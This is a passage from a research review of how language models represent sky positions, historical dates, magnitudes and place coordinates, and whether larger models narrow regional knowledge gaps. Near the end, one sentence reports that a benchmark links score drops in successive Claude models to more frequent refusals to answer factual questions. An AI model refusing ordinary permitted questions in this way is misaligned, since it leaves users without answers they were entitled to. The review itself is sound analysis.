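A test on the night sky separates the representation from the measuring method much better. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) studied seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They put the names of 188 objects, including bright stars and all 88 constellations, into 25 unfinished sentences about what lies nearby in the sky. They then reduced the activations to the eight directions with the most variation and predicted each object's position on a sphere with a linear rule fitted to the other objects. In six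 models, R² reached 0.65 to 0.85 in the best layers, with median errors of 12° to 21°. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so many predictions were accurate to within about a constellation.

A flat sky chart, like a world map, cuts the sphere along a line. Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared the distances between objects in the activations with those on a sphere and on a flat chart. The sphere accounted for the distances well. The chart's broken coordinate, which corresponds to longitude, contributed nothing once they set aside the dimensions that the chart and the sphere share. These models therefore encode the sky as a closed surface, at least when the sentence is about nearness. With more general sentences, such as those about an object's age or discovery, the position almost disappeared from the eight main directions.

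The activations also contained less information than the models could output. Of the seven models, gpt-oss-120b had the poorest map, but it placed more than 70% of the objects within 1° when prompted directly for coordinates and allowed to reason first.

The comparison between a sphere and a flat chart would also work for places on Earth. Gurnee and Tegmark had their probes predict latitude and longitude, so the resulting flat map does not show whether the underlying representation is flat.

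### Dates: the right era, but little order within a century

A timeline has ends but no break, so it is a simpler test of errors at the ends. Barenholtz's Llama-2 probe predicts the year of death with a median error of 95 years, over a range of nearly 2,800 years. The median error is 133 years for Pythia and 175 years for GloVe.

The R² of 0.78 makes the result look more precise than it is. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into three eras: before AD 500, from 500 to 1400, and after 1400. Predicting the average date of each person's era gives an R² of 0.80, and using the average for their century gives 1.00 after rounding.

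Within centuries, the Llama-2 predictions correlate with the true dates at only 0.12, and no other model does better on the same people. This need not be a separate failure. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, while the root-mean-square error of the Llama-2 probe works out to about 210 years. Random errors of that size would by themselves reduce the correlation to

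$$\frac{29}{\sqrt{29^2 + 210^2}} \approx 0.14$$

For places, Barenholtz found that the activations contained more local detail than the world probe recovered. But for dates, even after everything that a person's century predicts was removed, a new probe ordered people within centuries at 0.13, hardly better than before. If Llama-2 has learned finer dates, it does not encode them at the name in a form that a linear probe can use.

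A person's year of death is also a poor guide to the period that texts about them describe. John Keats and Thomas Carlyle were both born in 1795, but Keats died in 1821 and Carlyle in 1881. Texts about the two men share much of the same period vocabulary, so a probe that relied on it would tend to date their deaths too close together.

### Withholding the earliest and latest periods

Barenholtz also divided the figures into five periods, with about the same number of people in each, and withheld one period at a time from the probe's training. The table gives the median error in years. The second column, calculated from the published counts, shows how thinly the dataset covers early history.

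| Deaths withheld | People per decade | GloVe | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Llama-2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to AD 1150 | 33 | 644 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 310 | 174 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 350 | 156 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 350 | 183 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 360 | 398 | 328 | 337 |
| None (random split) | | 174 | 139 | 101 |

Withholding one of the three middle periods from training only slightly reduces the accuracy of the Llama-2 probe. It can date people from the seventeenth century after training on people from the sixteenth and nineteenth. When the earliest or latest period is withheld, the errors are three to five times as large as for the middle periods, because the probe has to extrapolate beyond its training dates.

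The latest period is the more informative of the two ends. It spans only 206 years, so an error of 337 years puts a person outside it. The error arose because the probe had no examples from which to learn that associations with *telephone* or *Soviet* imply a late date. Lack of text cannot be the reason, since there is surely more English text about the nineteenth and twentieth centuries than about any earlier ones.

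The earliest period spans more than 2,000 years, about ten times as long as any other, so there is far more room for large errors. It also has the fewest people per decade, and many of them are obscure. Because these causes are mixed together, the error of 509 years is not evidence that Llama-2 has learned less about antiquity. Periods of equal length would make a fairer comparison, though the earliest ones would contain very few people.

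Gurnee and Tegmark ran a similar test and found almost no loss. They withheld one century at a time and measured the proximity error, which is 0.5 for random predictions.

| | Llama-2, 7 billion | Llama-2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Historical figures, usual split | 0.129 | 0.115 |
| Historical figures, century withheld | 0.133 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books, usual split | 0.147 | 0.105 |
| Songs, films and books, decade withheld | 0.158 | 0.122 |

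The two studies are compatible. A single missing century usually has training examples on both sides, as Barenholtz's middle periods do. Gurnee and Tegmark also averaged over about 30 centuries, of which only two are at the ends. If the error rose from 0.13 to 0.19 for the two end centuries and stayed the same for the other 28, the average would rise by 0.004, which is the increase they report for the smaller model.

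The failure to extrapolate also occurs without a fitted probe. Feuerstein and colleagues applied their axis method to American presidents' State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 and to newspaper articles from 2020 to 2025. With the better of two models, they ordered the speeches by date with a τ of up to about 0.8, meaning about nine pairs in ten were in the right order. The method worked well for news between the dates that defined the axis, but earlier and later dates did not continue along the same line. They conclude that the axis follows the changing subjects of the news in a given period and is not a general scale of time.

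The work of Karkada and colleagues suggests another reason for errors at the ends of the scale. They find that years lie along a curve in a model's activations rather than a straight line. The strongest component rises through the middle of the timeline, then flattens or turns back before the end. In the mildest case, it is shaped like half a wave. If a timeline runs from 1000 to 2000 and a probe can use only this component, the best fit dates the year 1700 to 1738, 1900 to 1885 and 2000 to 1905, which compresses the twentieth century into 20 years. Further components correct this, but they are weaker, so noise affects them more.

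### Are early periods harder in history tests?

In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (2024), Hauser, Kondor and colleagues found that models did best on early history, even though historians know less about ancient societies than about modern ones. They made about 36,000 multiple-choice questions from the Seshat databank, which contains facts about more than 600 past societies. Each question asks whether something, such as writing, was present or absent in a given society and period, and whether the evidence for this is direct or only inferred.

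The score is a model's average accuracy across the four possible answers, so always answering *absent* would score 25%.

| Period | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8000–6000 BC | 55.3% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| 3500–3000 BC | 53.5% | 48.6% | 47.0% | 43.4% |
| 1500–1000 BC | 52.5% | 48.3% | 41.9% | 40.3% |
| AD 1–500 | 45.5% | 46.3% | 42.3% | 40.2% |
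| AD 1000–1500 | 43.8% | 43.0% | 39.3% | 36.9% |
| AD 1500–2000 | 38.7% | 39.7% | 36.5% | 35.5% |

All four models do worst in the most recent of these periods. The decline since about 1500 BC is well established, but the earliest scores are less certain. For 10,000 to 8000 BC, which is not in the table, GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 33.3% to 62.5%.

Early questions may be easier because general knowledge is enough to answer more of them. Answering that a Neolithic village had no gunpowder requires only a rough date for the invention of gunpowder. By 1600 some societies had it and others did not, so a reliable answer requires knowledge of the particular society. The mix of regions may also contribute. The models did poorly on Oceania, and one of the three Oceanian areas in the test, Hawaii, was settled so late that it can appear only in the later periods.

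These questions state the period, so they do not test whether a model can date events or people. A model could answer them well and still place a pharaoh 500 years too late. The high scores for early periods are therefore consistent with the probes' errors.

Newer work suggests that question format strongly affects scores. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history tests and found that scores drop sharply when questions are open rather than multiple-choice, and when they cover global rather than Western history. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) uses open questions from the Polish school-leaving examination and compares models with human candidates. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, wrote 400 questions based on the Chinese imperial examinations, covering eight dynasties. Scores by dynasty on a test like this would make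 it easier to compare periods, because the country and the written tradition stay largely the same.

The models that Hauser and colleagues tested are also old. According to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), nobody had systematically tested dedicated reasoning models on historical tasks.

### Sizes, weights and populations

Magnitudes often span a much wider range than dates. A mouse weighs about 20 grams and a large whale more than 20 tonnes, over a million times as much.

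Researchers have recovered magnitudes from text for more than a decade. Among the earlier work that Barenholtz cites, Gupta and colleagues (2015) predicted the populations and GDP of places from Word2Vec vectors. Grand and colleagues (2022) scored words along the line between two opposites, such as *small* and *large*, and recovered human ratings of size, danger and temperature. Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied numbers such as birth years and populations in language models, and describe the models' representation of them as monotonic, which means the values are in the right order but the distances between them may be wrong.

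A correlation alone can hide severe compression. Suppose a probe predicts the weights of a 20-gram mouse, a 20-kilogram dog and a 20-tonne whale, but moves every prediction halfway towards the middle on a logarithmic scale. It gets the dog's weight right but puts the mouse at about 630 grams and the whale at about 630 kilograms, each wrong by a factor of more than 30. The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and true weights is still exactly 1. Rank correlations, such as those that Manvi and colleagues report for population density, can hide compression too.

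Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, used a measure more sensitive to compression. They took the lengths, masses and prices that web pages give for many objects, and divided each scale into 12 buckets, each covering roughly one order of magnitude. They put each object's name into a sentence such as *The X is heavy* and fitted two kinds of linear probe to BERT's representation of the sentence. One probe predicted the logarithm of the object's typical value, and the other predicted how likely the object was to fall into each bucket. The table shows how often each probe picked the right bucket.

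| | Same guess for every object | BERT, predicting a value | BERT, predicting buckets | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 24% | 24% | 42% | 57% |
| Mass | 15% | 22% | 33% | 54% |
| Price | 24% | 19% | 33% | 48% |

The ceiling is below 100% because one name can cover objects of very different sizes. The probe that predicts a value is no better than a constant guess for length, and worse than one for price. But when Zhang and colleagues used the same probes to compare two objects, such as a person and a fox by weight, the value probe was right 71% of the time and the bucket probe 49%.

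Compression towards the middle would produce this pattern, because the value probe would keep the objects in order but put the extreme ones in the wrong buckets. Random errors could also produce it. Telling the two apart would require the accuracy for each bucket, but Zhang and colleagues emphasise overall scores. The version of BERT they used has only 110 million parameters, so the results are also a poor guide to current models.

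Ambiguous names add to the compression. A crane can be a bird of 5 kilograms or a machine of 50 tonnes. If a vector mixed both senses equally, a probe would predict about 500 kilograms, which is midway between the two on a logarithmic scale and wrong for both. Zhang and colleagues found that probes did better when trained on animals alone, where *crane* can mean only the bird. BERT's accuracy on mass with the bucket probe was 41% for animals and 33% for all objects, though a constant guess also did better on animals (30% against 15%).

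The way numbers are written matters too. Zhang and colleagues trained a second version of BERT on text in which every number appeared in scientific notation, with its order of magnitude written separately. The value probe's accuracy at comparing objects rose from 71% to 76%, but its accuracy at choosing buckets fell slightly.

Sometimes a magnitude is missing from the part of a model that researchers examine. Berdnikov and Liokumovich checked whether an object's distance from the centre of the recovered sky sphere reflects its real distance from Earth. They found no consistent relation, even though the stars in their set differ in distance by a factor of about a thousand. An object's distance from the centre depended most on whether it was a star or a constellation, and less on its frequency in text. All the sentences were about what an object appears close to in the sky, so the models may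 still contain information about the stars' distances.

Liétard and colleagues also tried to predict the populations of places with probes. The choice of scale affects whether the largest or smallest places are predicted less accurately. If a probe predicts plain numbers of people, an error of 10% for a city of 30 million adds as much to the total squared error as predicting zero for 3,600 towns of 50,000. The probe will then be fitted almost entirely to the largest cities. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage errors count equally, so small towns matter as much as Tokyo, but the estimates for both are pulled towards the population of a mid-sized city.

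## Models of different sizes: does scaling narrow the gaps?

Larger language models locate places more accurately on average, but the evidence is mixed on whether scaling narrows the gap between the towns they locate well and those they locate badly. The answer also depends on how one measures the gap.

### One improvement, two verdicts

Suppose a small model misplaces towns by an average of 10 units in one country and 20 in another, and a larger model reduces these errors to 4 and 12.

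| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error, first country | 10 | 4 |
| Error, second country | 20 | 12 |
| Absolute gap | 10 | 8 |
| Error ratio | 2 | 3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The second country's error fell by more units than the first's (8 against 6) but by a smaller proportion (40% against 60%), so the absolute gap between the two errors narrowed while their ratio grew.

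The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. For errors $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ in $N$ countries, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} |x_i - x_j|}{2N\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every country has the same error and close to 1 when one country out of many has all the error. For two countries with errors of 10 and 20, the numerator is 20 (the difference of 10, counted in both orders) and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 30 = 120, which gives 0.17. Halving every error changes neither the Gini coefficient nor the ratio.

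Someone who wants to find a town on a map cares about the error itself, which is smaller with the larger model for both countries. The ratio and the Gini coefficient are more useful for judging whether a developer's effort benefits some countries faster than others.

An average over all places can't settle either question, because it can keep improving while a few towns stay badly placed. Diaz and Madaio (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that scaling laws in general have this problem, since a single measure of performance can hide groups of people for whom larger models are no better. They present no data on locations.

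### Probes from 14 million parameters upwards

In the main study of coordinates and model size, Godey and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to six families of text-generating models (GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo, Pythia, mGPT and Llama-2) and several BERT-like families. R² generally rose with size within a family. In Pythia, it was 0.34 at 14 million parameters, 0.55 at 160 million, 0.68 at 1 billion and 0.75 at 2.8 billion. The larger BERT, with 336 million parameters, matched the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, so size was not the only factor.

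Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more numbers to work with. To check whether this explained the improvement, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. This is a weak control because a copy gives a linear probe no new information and only changes the effective strength of the ridge penalty. Compressing a large model's activations to the length of a small model's before fitting the probe would be more informative.

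In the Pythia family, the mean squared error fell on every continent as models grew, but the gaps between continents did not clearly narrow. The Gini coefficient of these errors rose with model size, both between countries and between continents. These results are consistent, because a constant gap becomes a larger ratio when all the errors fall. For example, squared errors of 400 and 800 might become 200 and 600. The paper prints the Gini formula without the 2 in the denominator, which would double every value but not affect the trend.

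Godey and colleagues conclude that larger models are more geographically biased. Their figures support this in relative terms but do not show that results got worse for any continent. Part of the inequality probably comes from their method of measuring error.

Squaring the errors is one reason. In the example with two countries, the Gini coefficient of the errors rises from 0.17 to 0.25, but that of the squared errors rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Squaring also gives great weight to a few badly misplaced towns. The test set has about 7,900 places, so a small country may have only a handful. Suppose every place has the same 10% chance of a very large error. Among countries with five test places, 59% would have no such error and the rest would have at least one, so their averages would differ greatly by chance alone. If larger models place most towns well and a few extremely badly, this chance variation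 would raise the Gini coefficient between countries. Shuffling the country labels and recalculating the coefficient would test for this effect. Chance cannot explain much of the rise between continents, which have hundreds of test places each.

Oceania has a different problem, the break in longitude at 180°. If 2% of its test places lie near the break and a probe misplaces them by 150°, those places add 450 to the continent's mean squared error. An error of 15° at every other place would add about 220. A larger model could do little to narrow the part of the gap caused by the break.

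### Latitude, country counts and population

Godey and colleagues also looked for factors that predict the error at individual places in the Pythia models. Southern places had larger errors, but this link slowly weakened as the models grew. This is compatible with the rising Gini coefficient, because errors can become more unequal across countries even as the north–south difference shrinks.

Compression towards the mean would weaken the link between latitude and error as R² rises, even without any special improvement in what models know about the south. If the mean latitude is 30° north and R² for latitude is 0.34, a least-squares probe puts places at 35° south about 43° too far north on average. At an R² of 0.75, the average shift is about 16°. For places at 50° north, the shift is southward and falls from about 13° to 5°. Random scatter then makes up more of the remaining error, so latitude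 predicts the error less well.

Errors tended to be smaller in countries that appear more often in the training text, but the correlation was mild and, for the smallest model, not statistically significant. Godey and colleagues searched 3.5 million documents from the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, and found 15 million matches for country names. Because they counted matches for whole countries, the correlation reflects only regional coverage.

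A place's population did not correlate with its error, possibly because of how the places were chosen. A village that passed the dataset's page-view filter is probably known for something, such as a battle or a ski resort, and may appear in the corpus as often as a much larger town. Population could still matter for places in general if people write more about large cities.

### New York City and the rest of the world

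Gurnee and Tegmark's Llama-2 probes also allow a comparison between places worldwide and the mostly obscure places in their New York City dataset. The table gives the share of variation each probe left unexplained (1 − R²).

| | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.119 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| United States | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.136 |
| New York City | 0.781 | 0.763 | 0.641 |
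| Gap, New York City and world | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.552 |
| Ratio, New York City to world | 6.6 | 7.3 | 7.2 |

From the smallest model to the largest, R² rose by 0.14 for New York and by only 0.03 for the world. From this, Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. The difference in R² narrowed, but the ratio of New York's unexplained share of variance to the world's rose from 6.6 to 7.2, because that share fell by 18% for New York and by 25% for the world. It fell most for the United States, by 32%, and the gap between the United States and the world narrowed on both measures.

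The New York map leaves more of the variance unexplained than the world map, but its errors in kilometres are far smaller because it covers a much smaller area. If latitudes in the world dataset have a standard deviation of 25°, an R² of 0.911 means a typical latitude error of about 830 km. If those in New York have a standard deviation of 0.08°, an R² of 0.359 means an error of about 7 km.

The gains also seem to have been uneven across countries. Gurnee and Tegmark calculated the proximity error for each country and then averaged over countries, which gives Tonga as much weight as the United States. This average was 0.071 for the smallest Llama-2, 0.068 for the middle one and 0.071 for the largest, so a tenfold increase in size brought no improvement. The same average over American states fell from 0.144 to 0.121. R² for the world could still rise because it counts every place equally,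 so countries with many places dominate it. The two measures also differ in other ways, so a direct comparison would need the change in kilometres for each country.

### Relative scaling laws

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, developed a method for measuring whether gaps narrow. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three English corpora, with between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations per model. The amount of computation $F$ covers both the size of a model and the amount of text it processes. Error usually falls as a power of it:

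$$E(F) = \alpha F^{-\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the starting level and $\beta$ the rate of improvement. Dividing the error of the group of interest by that of a reference group gives the relative scaling law:

$$\frac{E_{\text{group}}(F)}{E_{\text{reference}}(F)} = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}, \qquad \Delta\beta = \beta_{\text{reference}} - \beta_{\text{group}}$$

The constant $\gamma$ describes the initial disparity, and the sign of $\Delta\beta$ shows whether it grows or shrinks. If each tenfold increase in computation cuts the reference group's error by 20% and the other group's by 18%, the ratio of the second error to the first grows by 2.5% (0.82/0.80 = 1.025). The absolute gap may still shrink. If the errors start at 10 and 20, it falls from 10 to 8.4.

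Errors on different academic subjects converged as models grew. In models trained on the Nemotron-CC corpus, the error fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and technology questions and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions. The ratio of humanities error to science and technology error fell from 1.29 to 1.03, so the gap almost closed in both relative and absolute terms. Models trained on the other two corpora showed the same tendency.

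Scaling did not narrow the gap for every variety of English. Held and colleagues measured how well the models predicted written English from several countries, with American English as the reference. For each tenfold increase in computation, the relative gap narrowed by 0.3% to 0.5% for Canada, hardly changed for Singapore, and widened by 0.3% to 0.8% for Nigeria and by 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lanka. In models trained on the Common Pile, results for Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a percentage point of each other, but with the most computation they were about 5% and 2% worse, respectively, than for American English.

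Performance improved faster with model size for countries with more English-speaking internet users. The correlation between the logarithm of the number of such users and the rate of improvement was 0.82 to 0.84 across the ten varieties, while the starting level had no clear relation to it. Coverage may therefore affect how quickly a model improves with size as well as how well it does at a given size. If so, a comparison at one size cannot show which region will do worst at larger sizes.

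The changes are small. At 0.8% per tenfold increase, a millionfold increase in computation would raise Nigeria's error relative to America's by about 5%. These errors, like the perplexity scores of Dunn and colleagues, measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can place towns on a map. The study is best read as evidence that scaling does not narrow every gap, even when the error falls for everyone.

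### Rare facts: the gap widens before it narrows

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the largest recent comparison of knowledge by model size, sorts questions into seven tiers of obscurity. The questions cover facts such as founding years and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. The table shows how much accuracy rose with each tenfold increase in size across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

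| Tier | 1 (easiest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 7.2 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 22.4 | 7.7 | 2.2 |

Small models already answer most questions in the first tier, and even large open models answer few in the last, so larger models gain most in the middle tiers. With each tenfold increase in size, the gap between tiers 1 and 4 narrows by about 22 points, while the gap between tiers 4 and 7 widens by about 27.

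Part of this pattern comes from how *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* defines the tiers. For example, a question belongs to tier 4 if a particular model with 235 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 32 billion does not, so accuracy in similar models is almost certain to rise steeply around those sizes. Still, the overall link between size and accuracy holds across 19 developers, so it does not depend only on the models that set the tiers.

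Some models also answer many questions in the hardest tiers correctly. Without a reasoning step, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5% on tier 6. GPT-5 scored 43.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, though OpenAI does not publish their sizes. Reasoning first raised DeepSeek's score to 46.4%, which suggests that it had stored many of these facts but did not recall them immediately. Calderon and colleagues found something similar for rarely viewed Wikipedia pages.

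Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured rarity separately from the models' own performance. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. To 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19$$

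where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. It can be used to calculate what should happen to the gap between their most common topic, climate change (about 1.2 million works), and their rarest, school dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works). The error here is 1 minus the quality.

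| Parameters | Quality, common topic | Quality, rare topic | Absolute gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 2.1 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 3.5 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 5.0 |
| 10 trillion | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 6.8 |

The absolute gap widens until a model has a few hundred billion parameters and then narrows, while the error ratio keeps rising towards a limit of about 8. Two studies of the same topics could therefore reach different conclusions about whether scaling helps just because one tested small models and the other large ones.

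The last two rows go beyond the sizes used for the fit. DeepSeek V4 Pro actually scored 0.90 on climate change, almost exactly as calculated, but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the score on the rare topic to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, although the rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of frequency. A model can choose its ten best-known references from over a million works on climate change, but for rural school dropout it has to produce nearly a third of all existing works. Comparisons within topics avoid some of this problem, and they also show larger models recalling less prominent works. Among correctly recalled references, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

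Map accuracy may not follow the same curve, because a reference is either real or not, while a model can place a town on the right continent before it knows the province. But the gap can narrow in the same way on any score with a ceiling. Once a model places French towns almost perfectly, its accuracy for France can hardly rise, so any improvement for a country with little text coverage will narrow the absolute gap.

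### Coordinates in newer models

The coordinate probes of Godey and colleagues and of Gurnee and Tegmark cover no models newer than 2023. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, fitted similar probes to 17 newer models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They recovered a world map from every model. For the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, R² was 0.62 for one coordinate and 0.66 for the other, so small recent models still have only rough maps. They report accuracy only for the world as a whole, so their results don't show whether the regional gaps have changed.

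The main experiment by Wu and colleagues gives a reason for caution about scaling trends in general. They added a direction associated with a concept, such as Paris, to a model's activations and measured how much its predictions changed. The effect appeared to grow with model size, but the trend disappeared when they scaled the added direction to the size of each model's activations. They also note that the Qwen3 models come from separate training runs, so differences between them may not be due to size alone.

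Direct questions provide some evidence on recent models. In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) gave 14 models the coordinates of a town and asked them to name it. From the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to the one with 235 billion, the share of answers with the right country rose from 59.4% to 86.5%, but the share with the right town rose only from 1.0% to 2.8%, so the gap between the two grew from 58 to 84 percentage points. This resembles the early part of the curve for rare facts, where easy knowledge improves first.

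The scores for towns understate the improvement, because a near miss counts as an error. One of the points is in Canidelo, a suburb across the river from Porto, and a model that answered *Porto* would presumably get no credit. Truong and colleagues found that wrong answers were often prominent cities in the right country or region. A drop in typical error from 500 km to 50 km might therefore hardly raise the score. Measuring errors in kilometres would show how much more accurate the larger model is.

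Regional gaps remain in models of this generation. On average, the 14 models named 14.7% of towns correctly in North America and 11.0% in Western Europe, but 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. Performance on tasks that needed only calculation, such as finding the distance between two points, varied much less between regions, so difficulty in handling coordinates is not the main cause. But an average over models cannot show whether the gaps shrink with size. ListQA and WorldBench cannot show this either. In ListQA, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found the same weak continents in every model family, and the models in WorldBench all date from 2023.

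### More parameters, more text or different text

Developers usually increase model size and the amount of training text together, so comparing successive models cannot separate their effects. The Pythia models, however, all learned from the same text in the same order. The improvement that Godey and colleagues found within that family, and the rise in inequality, therefore come from size rather than new text.

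Held and colleagues separated the effects of model size and amount of text more directly. When they enlarged the models but kept the amount of text fixed, the gaps between varieties of English shifted much as before. (The paper gives the amount as 10 billion tokens in one place and about 500 million in another.) When they gave a model of fixed size more text, all the varieties improved at the same rate and the gaps with American English stayed almost constant. So in these experiments, the changes in relative performance came from model size.

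The model that received more text had only 40 million parameters, which limits the conclusion. If Huang and colleagues are right about capacity, a larger model might have learned the less common features of Nigerian English from the extra text.

The evidence is mixed on whether training on more text helps. Gurnee and Tegmark found much better maps in Llama-2 than in Pythia, and suspect that the cause is the amount of training text, 2 trillion tokens against 300 billion. The two corpora also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, it finds almost no improvement over time in knowledge of obscure facts, although newer models have generally learned from more text. The estimated gain is 0.13 percentage points a month, and the 95% confidence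 interval includes zero.

These findings could be reconciled if the Pythia models stopped training while they still had room for more facts, whereas recent models of the same size may be close to full. But developers have also changed how they filter text and how readily their models decline to answer, and either change could hide a gain in knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* attributes several score drops between successive Claude models to more frequent refusals.

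Adding text about neglected places may improve a model's accuracy on them more than adding more text with the usual mix of topics. Zhou and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on 20 countries with 1,000 extra sentences about each. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) did not test a controlled change to the training text, but it separated how well a model handles a language from how much local knowledge it can access in that language. With general language ability accounted for, questions about local culture were almost always easier in the local language. This advantage did not depend on how much text exists in the language, but it was larger in models developed in the region, especially for Chinese and Arabic. Developers in a region may choose more local text, but they may also train their models differently in other ways.

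*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on 3,132 questions about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. Models trained mainly on French had no consistent advantage on regional vocabulary. This could be because most French text is about national subjects or Paris, so adding more of it preserves the imbalance between regions. The regions also ranked in a similar order across model families. This could be because the models' training texts have similar gaps, or because the questions about some regions were harder.

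*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) identifies questions about regional knowledge on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance in either English or the local language. These questions are concentrated in particular countries. The training text may lack the facts needed to answer them, in which case a larger model trained on the same text could not learn those facts either.

The models that Held and colleagues trained could help to show whether scaling narrows the regional gaps in maps, because they are public and vary in size, amount of text and corpus. Researchers could fit coordinate probes to each model, using equal numbers of places from each region, and report the error in kilometres by region. This would show whether a larger model, more text or a different corpus most reduces the errors for African towns relative to European ones. The smallest models' maps may be too rough for this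 to be useful, and the largest models are still far smaller than current commercial ones.
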